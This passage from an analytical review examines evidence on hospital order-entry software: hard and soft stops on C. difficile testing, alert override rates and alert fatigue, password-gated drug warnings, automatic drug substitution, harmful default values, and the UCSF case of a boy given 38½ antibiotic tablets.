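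The gap between hard and soft stops is also much smaller here than at Cleveland, mainly because the study counted all C. difficile tests, including the many that never triggered an alert. Counting all tests can make the measured reduction much smaller. *Effectiveness of minimum retesting intervals in managing repetitive laboratory testing* reports 106,780 alerts on 722,179 tests at a Croatian university hospital. Clinicians cancelled 13% of the flagged tests, which reduced the total by only 1.9%. Blocking every flagged test would have reduced it by at most about 15%.

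A report from Westchester Medical Center in New York, *Head-to-Head Comparison of “Soft Stop” and “Hard Stop” alerts* (Sonia, Dzieniszewski and colleagues, 2026), seems to support hard stops more clearly. The hospital first used a warning against testing patients on laxatives. For six months, a physician also contacted everyone who ignored the warning and asked them to cancel the test. The hospital's infection ratio (reported infections divided by the number expected) did not change. It fell after the hospital replaced the warning with a hard stop.

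However, US hospitals must report a positive C. difficile test after the third day of a stay as a hospital-onset infection, whether or not the patient is ill. Blocking tests therefore lowers the reported rate even if just as many patients are ill. Before the project, 35 of 89 patients with positive tests at Westchester had recently taken laxatives. If the block had prevented only those 35 tests, reported infections would have fallen by 39%. How much treatment patients receive is a better measure. At Newport Hospital, days on the two main drugs for C. difficile fell from 23.7 to 16.2 per 1,000 patient-days after approval became mandatory, which suggests that fewer carriers were getting unnecessary treatment.

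The Westchester study compared the same hospital before and after each change, so anything else that changed at the same time could have affected the result. For example, the hospital had also trained departments that ordered many tests, and a delayed effect of that training could have contributed. The problem is more obvious in Shallal and colleagues' study of a hard stop at five Michigan hospitals, because its "before" period ended in December 2019 and its "after" period began in April 2020, during the pandemic.

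Hospitals also tend to act when their infection numbers are unusually high, as Westchester did. Suppose a hospital averages 10 infections a quarter and introduces a block after a quarter with 16. The next quarter will probably be closer to 10 even if the block does nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A control group would show the same drop, which is why Sarkisian and colleagues argue for random assignment. Newport's researchers instead compared trends over the 18 months before and the 18 months after the change. Reported infections had been rising before it and fell afterwards, which is harder to explain as regression to the mean.

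Few of these studies looked closely at what happened to patients whose tests were blocked. *Diagnostic stewardship for Clostridioides difficile testing in an acute care hospital* (Berg, Ayres and colleagues, 2023) did so at two Pennsylvania hospitals where infection-control staff reviewed every order. The staff judged 429 of 3,395 orders unjustified but cancelled only 217. The rest went ahead because the clinician disagreed or could not be reached. The researchers checked the 30 days after each cancellation and found two patients in total with a delayed diagnosis, about 1% of the cancelled orders. Neither came to harm. Reported infections fell by 13%, but the confidence interval runs from a 27% fall to a 5% rise.

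### Predicting which tests will be useless

A rule against same-day duplicates misses much of the waste in hospital testing. Doctors often order a complete blood count, which measures red cells, white cells and platelets, every day for patients whose results barely change. *SmartAlert* (Liang, Amrollahi and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine-learning system that predicts when a patient's next count will be stable and warns the clinician that a repeat is unlikely to be useful.

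A randomized pilot tested SmartAlert in 9,270 admissions across eight units at two hospitals from August 2024 to March 2025. In the control group, the system recorded when the warning would have appeared but didn't display it, so the difference between the groups doesn't include tests that clinicians would have skipped anyway. In the 52 hours after a warning was shown or withheld, patients whose clinicians saw it averaged 1.54 blood counts, compared with 1.82 in the control group. That is 15% fewer, or roughly one test avoided for every three or four warnings. The pilot found no adverse effect on its safety measures, although it could have missed a rare harm.

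The 15% is not directly comparable with the 84% at UCLA because the trials measured different things. The UCLA trial measured whether the flagged order went ahead, while the SmartAlert pilot included every blood count over about two days, even any that clinicians ordered for a new reason. The UCLA warnings also usually showed clinicians an actual result, while SmartAlert could show only a forecast.

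SmartAlert's reliance on a forecast is also a good reason to let clinicians dismiss its warning. When it wrongly predicts a stable count, the patient's blood has changed and the test would have shown it, so a hard stop based on the same predictions would withhold the test from some of the patients who needed it most. Cleveland's block carries less of this risk because the clinician usually still has that day's result when the block wrongly refuses a test.

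## Drug warnings that clinicians dismiss

Clinicians often dismiss the drug warnings that order-entry software shows them. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. Clinicians often had good reason to dismiss the warnings. When researchers checked the overrides against patients' records, they judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate, depending on the study and the type of warning.

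### What an override rate leaves out

An override rate doesn't show whether the warnings were right or whether anyone read them. It can also miss warnings that changed what a doctor did. One of the most common reasons for an override in the review was "will monitor". A doctor who keeps the order but watches the patient more closely has acted on the warning, even though the log records an override.

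Logs can also overstate how often clinicians follow warnings. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) examined 382 warnings from the emergency department of a hospital in Seoul. The log listed 182 of them as accepted, but in at least 155 of those cases the doctor placed the same order again within 48 hours.

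*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) counted 4,446,730 warnings over 31 months at two hospitals in Riyadh. Doctors overrode 95.2% of them. For inpatients, the software produced more than three warnings for every drug ordered. Nearly 80% of all warnings concerned duplicate drugs. A doctor who made up a nine-milligram dose of warfarin from tablets of different strengths could trigger several duplicate warnings with one prescription.

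Two pharmacists checked 307 of the overrides and judged 79% appropriate. They also found that 80% of the warnings had appeared as the software's rules required, so many warnings were correct under the rules but not worth following. The sample contained similar numbers of common and rare warnings. Weighting each type by how often doctors overrode it raises the appropriate share to about 87%. Allergy warnings barely affect that figure because they were a tiny part of the total, but for newly recorded allergies, the pharmacists judged only 16 of 37 overrides appropriate.

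Doctors in Riyadh usually gave no useful reason for overriding a warning. For 43% of overrides they chose "Physician Approved Override" from the menu, and for another 38% they selected no reason. When they typed a reason, about two-thirds of the entries were meaningless, such as "Gjgfh". This fits the Philadelphia painkiller trial, where making clinicians enter a reason had no detectable effect on their orders.

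Judgments about whether an override was appropriate also have weaknesses. In most of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the raters agreed closely, but they were applying criteria that their own team had written. Under some criteria, a promise to monitor the patient counted as a good reason to override a warning, whether or not the monitoring happened. Differences in the criteria and in the warnings themselves may explain why the share of drug-interaction overrides judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%.

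### Why a careful clinician might override nine warnings in ten

Suppose clinicians place 1,000 orders, of which 10 are harmful. The check flags 9 of the harmful orders and 99 of the 990 harmless ones. Its miss rate and its false positive rate are both 10%, which sounds respectable. But only 9 of its 108 flags are right:

$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{9}{9+99} \approx 8.3\%.$$

A clinician who judged every warning correctly would override the other 99, or about 92%. The table compares this clinician with two less careful ones.

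| Clinician | Harmless orders kept, of 99 flagged | Harmful orders kept, of 9 flagged | Override rate | Share of overrides that were appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every warning correctly | 99 | 0 | 91.7% | 100% |
| Misses a third of the correct warnings | 99 | 3 | 94.4% | 97.1% |
| Dismisses everything unread | 99 | 9 | 100% | 91.7% |

The override rates of the best and worst clinicians differ by only about eight percentage points, and the last column separates them no better. A clinician who overrides every warning without reading it still does so appropriately 92% of the time, because 92% of the warnings are wrong. So neither a high override rate nor a high rate of appropriate overrides shows whether a clinician is careful. The same is true for a person who approves nearly every command an AI agent proposes.

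The important number is how many of the nine correct warnings the clinician heeds. The Seoul study comes close to measuring this. Its reviewers judged 28 of the 382 warnings (7.3%) relevant to the patient, so doctors who responded perfectly would have overridden 92.7%. The real doctors overrode almost the same share, 92.9%, but their overrides included more than half of the relevant warnings (15 of 28).

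The doctors weren't dismissing warnings at random, though, since they overrode 96% of the irrelevant ones. The study has important limits. Park and colleagues deliberately chose 20 warnings that doctors often overrode, and these were passive alerts that nobody had to answer. Reviewers reached only fair agreement on whether a doctor had responded appropriately. Only 28 warnings were relevant, so a few different verdicts would change the result considerably.

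Some drug warnings are more reliable than those in the example. Carli, Fahrni and colleagues (2018), in *Quality of Decision Support in Computerized Provider Order Entry*, found that positive predictive values mostly fell between 20% and 40%, although a few were below 3%. At 20% to 40%, a careful clinician would override 60% to 80% of warnings, so good judgment alone would not explain an override rate of 95%. Inattention would then be a reasonable suspicion, but only if someone had measured the positive predictive value of those particular warnings.

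The quality of warnings can greatly affect both how often clinicians override them and how often those overrides are appropriate, as a software change in Boston shows. Brigham and Women's Hospital replaced an ordering system that its staff had tailored for years with a commercial one. *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong, Wright and colleagues, 2017) found much higher rates of both warnings and overrides under the commercial system. Poly and colleagues list studies of the hospital's intensive care units from before and after the change. For kidney-related warnings, the override rate rose from 74.4% to 97.1%, and the share of overrides that reviewers considered appropriate rose from 27% to 87.5%.

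The commercial system warned about routine orders for electrolytes such as potassium, which the old system had not flagged, so doctors were right to dismiss more of its warnings. Their judgment had probably not improved. A hospital that tracked only whether overrides were appropriate would have seen a large improvement even though its warnings had become worse.

### Evidence that attention declines

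*Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) quotes a definition of alert fatigue as a decline in a physician's response to a type of alert after repeated exposure. By this definition, a doctor who repeatedly and correctly dismisses a useless warning is not necessarily fatigued. One clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* drew the same distinction: "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there".

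If clinicians dismiss a warning because they have correctly judged it useless, the hospital can remove it and lose nothing. But if they are fatigued by the number of warnings, the useless ones are doing harm, because clinicians are also dismissing warnings they would have heeded had there been fewer.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations for alert fatigue using the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York City. One was overload, in which clinicians receive too much information to pick out what matters. The other was desensitization, in which a warning loses its effect as it becomes familiar. The records covered more than 1.2 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and about 326,000 drug warnings.

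The results for reminders fit the overload explanation better. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional one they received per visit. Acceptance was 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference to acceptance.

These figures compare different clinicians rather than following the same ones as their reminders increased. Those who received more reminders also tended to have sicker patients, and although the analysis adjusted for this, other differences could remain. Repeats are also less likely to give a clinician new information, so ignoring them may be good judgment. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders, not fewer. Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured difference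 between patients explains this result.

Ancker and colleagues found little sign of desensitization. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one of six newly introduced reminders. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and late in the season many patients would already have been vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders are too few to settle the question. In an earlier study they cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial did fall, from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

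The clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings, so even a severe decline in acceptance would have been hard to detect.

Allergy warnings have a longer record. Légat and colleagues cite a study of two large US medical centres in which clinicians overrode 83.3% of these warnings in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013. The share they accepted therefore fell by about a quarter, from 16.7% to 12.4%. Fatigue could explain the fall, but so could a growing number of outdated or mistaken entries in patients' allergy lists, which would make more of the warnings wrong.

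More recent figures from Alabama are harder to explain by good judgment alone. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, examined 101,492 allergy warnings from one hospital in 2023. Clinicians overrode 98.9% of them. The rate was 98.5% when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening and 98.9% when it was not. It was 98.8% when the hospital had no record of ever giving the patient the drug, which is when a warning should be most informative.

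A clinician who weighed each warning would presumably treat a past anaphylactic reaction differently from nausea. Doctors at the hospital also told Masud and colleagues that they often expect the warnings and select a meaningless reason to get past them. But the study didn't assess whether individual overrides were appropriate, and most of the warnings concerned a drug other than the one on the patient's allergy list. The near-identical override rates strongly suggest that clinicians dismiss warnings automatically, but don't show how many good warnings they missed as a result.

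Ancker and colleagues cite one small study that directly links unimportant warnings to mistaken overrides. Experts reviewed records to find drug interaction warnings that clinicians had been wrong to override. The only factor associated with these mistakes was the number of unimportant warnings that had arrived at the same time. This is what we would expect if unimportant warnings distract clinicians from important ones, and good judgment can't explain these overrides because they were wrong.

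### When a wrong override harms a patient

Researchers at Brigham and Women's also tracked what happened to patients after clinicians overrode high-dose warnings in six intensive care units (Wong, Rehr and colleagues, 2018, *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides*). Clinicians overrode 93% of the warnings, and reviewers judged 88.8% of the overrides appropriate. The paper reports 5.0 drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 1.3 per 100 appropriate ones, which looks like a fourfold increase in risk.

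However, the inappropriate overrides led to only one injury. The rates include only overrides after which the patient received the drug, and there were 20 of these in the inappropriate group and 791 in the appropriate group. If the 11 injuries had been distributed at random among these 811 cases, at least one would have been in the inappropriate group about a quarter of the time. The paper gives a probability below one in a thousand, which is hard to reconcile with its counts.

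When patients who never received the drug are included, injuries were no more common after inappropriate overrides (1 of 159, or 0.6%) than after appropriate ones (10 of 1,259, or 0.8%). This is probably because pharmacists, nurses or other doctors caught most of the bad orders, since only 20 of the 159 reached the patient.

A larger study by the same group covered 2,448 overrides of several types of warning. Again counting only cases in which the patient received the drug, it found 16.5 harmful events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones, or about six times the risk after an inappropriate override. This is stronger evidence, but 52 of the 56 events were only possibly due to the drug. Most were abnormal readings on a heart tracing, which signal a risk of a dangerous rhythm.

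The result is also partly circular, because reviewers used the patient's earlier heart reading to help decide whether an override was appropriate. Patients whose reading was already high were more likely to be in the inappropriate group, and also more likely to cross the threshold for a harmful event whatever the doctor ordered. The true difference in risk is therefore probably smaller than sixfold.

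Other studies have found few injuries. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) summarises research that examined more than 47,000 overridden warnings in intensive care and identified seven injuries. These injuries were also more likely after a mistaken override. The evidence suggests that ignoring a correct warning is riskier than ignoring a wrong one. It doesn't show how many injuries alert fatigue causes, because none of these studies compared the same clinicians with and without the excess warnings.

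### Sending fewer and better warnings

If bad warnings distract clinicians from good ones, the obvious remedy is to remove the bad ones. At Brigham and Women's, dose warnings for drugs given as a continuous infusion were an easy place to start. They made up nearly a third of the overridden dose warnings, and 426 of those 429 overrides were appropriate. Many of the doses followed the hospital's own guidelines.

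Using more information about the patient also reduces the share of warnings that are false alarms. In one study that Carli and colleagues reviewed, adding laboratory results and a few other details raised the positive predictive value of warnings from 12.2% to 23.3%. Another study examined warnings that a drug might be destroying a patient's platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. Warning whenever the platelet count was below a fixed limit gave a positive predictive value of 36%, while warning only after the count had dropped by half between two tests gave 83%. However, the second rule can miss a patient whose count falls gradually.

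Screening interaction warnings for importance seems to make clinicians more willing to accept them. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 screened warnings in primary-care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, and clinicians accepted 40%. The researchers then sampled overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often and judged 68.2% appropriate. The other 158 overrides in the sample exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. Screening can lower the share of overrides that are appropriate, because it removes warnings that clinicians would be right to dismiss.

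Override rates can fall without clinicians paying more attention. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital removed irrelevant interaction warnings. In the worked example above, removing 50 of the 99 false alarms would cut the override rate of a perfect clinician, who already reads every warning, from 92% to 84%. To show that attention had improved, a study would have to find that clinicians heeded more of the correct warnings, or that fewer dangerous orders reached patients.

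*Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports a randomized trial in which nine Dutch intensive care units switched, in random order, to software that warned only about drug interactions posing a high risk to intensive-care patients. After the switch, patients received 12% to 14% fewer high-risk drug combinations and spent less time in intensive care. Staff also properly monitored a larger share of the high-risk combinations they did give.

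This trial is the best evidence here for targeted warnings, because it counts the drugs patients received, not clicks on warnings. But it doesn't isolate the effect of removing bad warnings, because four of the nine units hadn't used interaction warnings before. In those units, the trial compared targeted warnings with none, so some of the benefit may have come from adding good warnings. AHRQ nevertheless finds moderate evidence that targeted or improved drug warnings prevent injuries, a higher rating than it gives the evidence for drug warnings in general.

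### Filtering out repeats and false allergies

Repeated warnings are promising candidates for suppression. About a third of the drug warnings in Ancker and colleagues' study had already appeared to the same clinician for the same patient that year. Once clinicians had overridden a drug warning, they overrode later repeats 99.9% of the time, so suppressing those repeats would have changed almost no orders. The main danger is that the patient's condition may have changed since the first override, for example if their kidneys have begun to fail. A sensible filter would therefore show the warning again when a relevant test result gets worse.

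Masud and colleagues propose a similar filter for allergy warnings. In 70% of the warnings they studied, the patient had received the same drug before, and in 52% the patient had received it after someone recorded the allergy. They conclude that a filter could safely suppress between 52% and 70% of the warnings, but they didn't test one.

The lower figure is much easier to defend because in the remaining 18%, the hospital had given the drug only before recording the allergy, and that dose could have caused the reaction. Even a later dose shows only that the patient received the drug, so the filter should also check that no reaction followed.

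The data also cast doubt on whether filtering would quickly restore clinicians' attention. If the hospital had suppressed all 70%, about 30,000 warnings would have remained, and clinicians were already overriding 98.8% of those. They would also have lost 718 of the 1,074 warnings that they accepted that year. Some of those acceptances may have been unnecessary, but the hospital would need to check them before turning the warnings off. The filter would save a great deal of clicking, but a trial would be needed to find out whether clinicians would start to read the remaining warnings.

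### Requiring a password

Another approach is to make warnings harder to dismiss. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) describes a system at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan. When a doctor orders two drugs that the manufacturer says patients should not take together, the software blocks the order until the doctor enters a password. The password changes daily, and the doctor has to get it from a hospital pharmacist. The system is a hard stop that a third party can lift, much like the one in Philadelphia.

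The software logged 1,449 of these warnings in a year. Combining repeats that involved the same doctor, patient and pair of drugs left 170. Doctors cancelled 59 of those orders (34.7%) and obtained the password for the other 111 (65.3%). The cancelled orders included dangerous combinations, such as the antifungal drug voriconazole with the sleeping pill triazolam.

Doctors are unlikely to phone a pharmacist without thinking, as they might when clicking through a pop-up. The 65.3% override rate is therefore useful evidence that clinicians often disagree with drug warnings for reasons other than fatigue. Those reasons are unclear because nearly all the doctors selected "others" from the menu.

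The patients' records showed no harm from the 111 overridden combinations in up to 28 months of follow-up. Even if the records captured every injury, finding none in 111 cases is compatible with a true injury rate of nearly 3%. The study also had no comparison group, so we can't tell how many of the 59 cancelled orders an ordinary warning would have stopped. Nasuhara and colleagues think the password is useful but worry about the burden on doctors. They suggest suppressing the warning when the same doctor has already overridden it for the same patient and drugs.

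### Do the warnings improve care?

Warnings can prevent harm even when clinicians override more than 90% of them. In the worked example, a clinician who accepts only five of the 108 warnings has an override rate of 95%. If all five are correct, the number of harmful orders that go ahead falls from 10 to 5.

The 2025 review by Bell and colleagues, in which 58 of 69 studies found better prescribing, is consistent with this. But the benefit was less common in the stronger designs. Only 8 of the 13 randomized trials found one, compared with 50 of the 56 studies that followed prescribing over time or compared it before and after a change. Some of the trials may have been too small to detect a real improvement. But in the weaker studies, other changes can look like an effect of the warnings, and only 12 of the 56 accounted for seasonal differences. The randomized trials also had flaws. Only two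 clearly concealed which group the next participant would join, a precaution that stops researchers from steering people into one group.

Few studies measured what happened to patients (10 according to the review's abstract, 11 according to its text). Seven of them found a benefit, such as fewer falls or less kidney damage. One found a rise in infections after surgery, although its researchers considered the rate acceptable. AHRQ also notes that studies have generally measured the benefits of warnings separately from their harms, such as alert fatigue. A hospital that wants to know whether its warnings do more good than harm would have to measure both at once.

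## When hospital software changes the order itself

A warning or a hard stop leaves the clinician to write a better order. Hospital software can also change the order by replacing the drug, overwriting the dose or ending the treatment after a set time. These edits save work because nobody has to answer a warning or phone the pharmacy. But when an edit is wrong, the patient may receive a treatment that no clinician chose.

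### Swapping a drug, and swapping it back

Each hospital has a formulary, a list of the drugs it normally uses, and patients often arrive taking a drug that isn't on it. Many of those drugs have similar alternatives. For example, someone who takes one ACE inhibitor, a common type of blood-pressure drug, can usually take another for a few days. Under automatic therapeutic substitution, the hospital swaps the drug according to a standing rule, so nobody has to work out a replacement for each patient.

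Maxwell, Amerine and colleagues (2021) studied these swaps in *Impact of clinical decision support therapeutic interchanges on hospital discharge medication omissions and duplications*. The study took place at an academic medical center in North Carolina with more than 900 beds. The center's pharmacy and therapeutics committee decides in advance which drug replaces which, and at what strength, dose and frequency. Pharmacists can then make the substitution themselves. In July 2017 the hospital began adding alerts that showed the approved replacement to any doctor who ordered a drug outside the formulary. The alerts made the swap a disclosed edit, because the doctor saw the replacement while placing the order.

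The alerts raised the share of swaps that followed the committee's rule from 63.6% to 73.0%. More than a quarter still did not follow it, although the rule specified the replacement completely.

A larger problem arose at discharge. The swap is meant to last only for the hospital stay, so someone has to reverse it when the patient goes home. Maxwell and colleagues compared 737 substitutions from the six months before the alerts with 733 from the six months after. The substitutions covered nine types of drug, including treatments for high blood pressure, allergies and glaucoma.

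| Error on the discharge list | Before the alerts (737 swaps) | After the alerts (733 swaps) |
|---|---|---|
| Omission: neither the patient's own drug nor the replacement | 61 (8.3%) | 60 (8.2%) |
| Duplication: two drugs of the same type | 28 (3.8%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Hospital's replacement still on the list | 89 (12.1%) | 92 (12.6%) |
| Any of these | 158 (21.4%) | 152 (20.7%) |

About one swap in five ended in an error, with or without the alerts. The study's main measure, omissions and duplications combined, fell from 12.1% to 11.2%. The confidence interval for that change runs from a fall of 4.2 percentage points to a rise of 2.3, so the alerts might have helped a little, but there is no good evidence that they did.

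Omissions are probably the most worrying of these errors, because the patient goes home without any drug for the condition. Duplications can be dangerous too, since two blood-pressure drugs of the same type may lower the pressure too far. Going home on the hospital's drug alone is usually less serious, because the committee chose it as an equivalent, but it can turn into a duplication. The rows of the table add up to more than the totals because some swaps count twice. The overlap implies that the hospital's replacement was one of the two drugs in 42 of the 50 duplications.

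The alerts appeared when a doctor ordered the drug, not when the patient left, so it isn't surprising that they failed to prevent these errors. An earlier study by Kang and colleagues tested an alert that covered both admission and discharge, and errors at discharge fell from 64.5% of swaps to 16.3%. Maxwell and colleagues attribute much of that drop to substitution being new at Kang's hospital, which made everyone more aware of it. They may be right, but the timing of the alert seems at least as good an explanation. Kang's study covered only three types of drug, and discharge errors were not its main measure, so it can't show which explanation is correct.

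Another feature of the North Carolina software probably did help. The discharge screen grouped drugs of the same type, and Maxwell and colleagues credit this for duplications being the least common error. The software did this both before and after the alerts were introduced, so the study couldn't measure the effect. Still, a doctor can spot two similar drugs listed together more easily than a missing one, and omissions were more than twice as common as duplications.

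The swaps did not cause all of these errors. Doctors also make mistakes with drugs that nobody has replaced, and they sometimes change a patient's usual drug on purpose. The researchers looked for explanations only in the pharmacists' notes, so they probably counted some deliberate changes as errors. A 2020 study by Popp and colleagues, also cited in the paper, found that errors at discharge were 70% more common for swapped drugs than for others. If the same was true in North Carolina, about 9% of the swaps caused an error.

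Popp's team also followed up 497 hospital stays and found that substitution did not predict whether patients came back to the hospital or its emergency department within 90 days. Maxwell and colleagues conclude that the practice is safe, but those results don't establish that. Going without a blood-pressure drug may take years to cause a stroke, and a study of 497 stays could easily miss a rare harm.

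### Values that the software fills in

A default is a value the software enters unless the clinician changes it. Most defaults appear before the clinician has proposed anything, so they aren't strictly edits. But a default becomes an edit if it replaces something the clinician chose.

The University of Pennsylvania's hospitals used a default of this kind to reduce prescriptions for brand-name drugs, which usually cost more than generics with the same active ingredient. The software began changing every prescription to the generic, if one existed, unless the doctor ticked a box labelled "dispense as written". According to Penn Medicine, Patel and colleagues (2016) found that generics immediately rose from 75% of prescriptions to 98%. Penn Medicine's *Default options increase generic prescribing rates* reports that the effect was still there two and a half years later.

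The share of prescriptions for brand-name drugs therefore fell from about 25% to 2%, even though doctors could keep the brand with one click. Most of the earlier brand-name prescriptions must have come from habit or the menu's layout, since a doctor with a strong preference would have ticked the box.

The default may sometimes have been wrong, despite the 98% figure. Doctors can forget to tick a box, just as they can dismiss a good warning, and some may have wanted the brand for a particular patient. But a generic is a very close substitute, so a mistaken switch would seldom do much harm. A default that chose between different drugs or doses could influence doctors just as much and do far more harm when it was wrong.

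An analysis by the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority (2013), a state agency, shows how defaults can go wrong. According to I Advance Senior Care's *EHR default values could lead to medication errors*, the agency's analysts began with 1,249 incident reports from June 2004 to February 2013. Of these, 487 contained the word "default", and the analysts confirmed that 324 of those concerned default values in the software.

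The most common problem was timing, with 200 reports. Hospitals give many drugs at standard hours, and the software may delay a new order until the next one. If a doctor orders an antibiotic at 8 p.m. and the next standard hour is midnight, a patient with a serious infection could wait four hours for the first dose. Another 71 reports concerned wrong doses, and 28 concerned automatic stops, which end an order after a set period unless someone renews it.

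In 168 of the reports, the analysts could tell where the wrong value came from. In 128 of these, somebody had failed to change the default, in 16 the software had filled in a field the user left blank, and in 19 it had overwritten what the user entered. Those 19 are the clearest examples of a silent edit, because the software replaced a choice that a clinician had made.

A default can also make a correct prescription wrong by filling in an empty field. Pharmacy Connection, a magazine for pharmacists in Ontario, describes a patient who was prescribed one tablet of metformin, a diabetes drug, twice a day. When a staff member at a community pharmacy typed in the drug's name, the software filled in the directions as two tablets twice a day. Neither the staff member nor the pharmacist who checked the entry noticed, so the pharmacy prepared the drug with instructions to take double the prescribed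 dose.

The Pennsylvania error reports described no harm in 314 cases, an unsafe condition in six, and temporary harm to the patient in the other four. One of those four patients received too much of a muscle relaxant because someone accepted the default dose, and another received morphine too soon after the previous dose because someone accepted the default time.

Relias Media's *Default values in electronic health records pose patient safety and liability risks* describes the remaining two cases in more detail. In both, the order was correct when the doctor placed it. In one, the software gave an antibiotic order a default stop time of 48 hours. Nobody renewed the order, so the patient went without antibiotics and on the third day had a temperature that reached 102.3°F (39.1°C). In the other, a doctor ordered a nasal spray to reduce urine output. The software ticked a box by default that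 assigned the spray to the respiratory therapists, who did not give that drug at this hospital. The nurses thought the therapists were giving it, and the patient missed five doses before a doctor, worried by rising sodium levels, asked what had happened.

An automatic stop is meant to prevent a treatment from continuing after the patient no longer needs it, but it relies on someone remembering to renew the treatment if the patient still needs it. The Philadelphia hard stop had the same weakness, since it relied on clinicians remembering to phone the pharmacy.

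We can't tell from the 324 reports how often defaults cause errors, because we don't know how many orders contained a default or what share of the errors staff reported. Rishi Agrawal, a Chicago pediatrician interviewed by Relias Media, points out that the analysis also leaves out cases where the software prevented an error by prompting for a proper value or correcting a mistaken one. A default that caused ten errors and prevented a thousand would appear in this kind of data only as a cause of errors.

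Silent edits are probably underrepresented too. A nurse who forgets to change a default may realize it later, but a doctor whose entry the software has replaced may never find out, and the analysts could find only reports that contained the word "default". The true number of overwritten entries could therefore be well above 19. The 97% figure for reports without harm is also uncertain, because we don't know whether staff were more likely to report harmful errors or harmless ones.

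The Authority recommends that hospitals check whether users can easily tell what they entered from what the system entered. It also recommends reviewing defaults regularly, since nine of the reports described defaults that no longer matched practice. Agrawal's hospital goes further by listing commonly used drugs on its order forms but requiring a clinician to select each one, so no drug goes to a patient just because nobody unticked it.

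### How one tablet became 38½

In 2013, staff at the University of California, San Francisco gave a 16-year-old boy 38½ antibiotic tablets instead of one. Robert Wachter, a senior physician there, interviewed the people involved for his book *The Digital Doctor* and discussed the case in Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015).

The boy had a rare genetic disease that causes repeated infections, and he had come in for a colonoscopy. At home he took one tablet of Septra twice a day. Septra is another brand name for the antibiotic in the Philadelphia warfarin trial.

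In *Hope, hype and harm at the dawn of medicine's computer age*, a review of Wachter's book, Salber (2015) explains that the error began when the resident physician corrected an order. She had entered the dose in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and a pharmacist told her to change it to 160 milligrams, the amount in one tablet. She typed 160, meaning the total dose, but the software kept the unit from the previous order and recorded 160 milligrams for every kilogram the boy weighed.

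The numbers in the different accounts fit together. If the boy weighed $w$ kilograms and each tablet contained 160 milligrams, then

$$\text{tablets} = \frac{160 \text{ mg/kg} \times w \text{ kg}}{160 \text{ mg per tablet}} = w.$$

The software had in effect ordered one tablet per kilogram, so a heavier patient would have received more. The total of 38½ tablets implies a weight of about 38½ kilograms and a dose of roughly 6,160 milligrams.

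The software warned the doctor and then the pharmacist. Either could have stopped the order, but both ignored the warning. Wachter blames alert fatigue. The pharmacist was working in a cramped room with three others while alerts appeared on one medication after another.

The order then went to a robot, which collected the tablets. Wachter thinks a technician counting them out of a jar would have stopped about halfway and asked what was going on.

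The last person who could have caught the error was a nurse, Brooke Levitt, who had worked at the hospital for ten months and was covering a ward she didn't know. According to WGBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), she thought the dose seemed large and considered asking the head nurse, but didn't because the head nurse was busy. She wondered whether the boy was in a research program. When she scanned the first tablet, the barcode system confirmed that he should have the full dose. Salber adds that the boy's mother had told him he would probably have to take a lot of pills before the procedure.

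The patient swallowed the tablets. The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016) reports that he later complained of anxiety, mild confusion and tingling so strong that he felt "numb all over". He then had a major seizure and spent about an extra week in intensive care, but survived.

The software applied a default unit that the doctor failed to change, so it recorded a different dose from the one she meant to order. The result was much the same as a silent edit, though it was not quite an edit in the usual sense because nobody had written a rule to increase the dose.

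The case also shows why later checks may not catch a bad edit. A barcode scan compares the tablet with the order, so it can catch a nurse who has picked up the wrong drug but can't detect an error in the order itself. The robot likewise supplied whatever the order called for. Once the order contained the wrong dose, the remaining technology made the boy more likely to receive exactly that dose.

The people involved also relied on one another. Levitt told Wachter that she found the order odd, but everything around her suggested it was right. She also knew a doctor and a pharmacist had already approved it. In the Boston intensive-care study of high doses, by contrast, staff probably caught most of the bad orders. Additional reviewers are valuable, but each adds less protection if they assume the others have checked.

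Mistakes with units also happen outside San Francisco. A peer-review draft of *Characteristics of Pharmacist's interventions triggered by prescribing errors* (Videau, Charpiat and colleagues, 2021), a study of French hospitals, mentions an order for 150 ampoules a day of a painkiller that should have been 150 milligrams. Pharmacists in the study recorded 331,678 interventions and attributed 8.2% of them to the ordering software. The 8.2% is a share of the problems that pharmacists caught, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur or how many were missed.

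In UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), Wachter says patients are far safer with computers than without them. But he complains that companies design the software without enough testing by the people who will use it.

### Would it have been safer to edit the dose?

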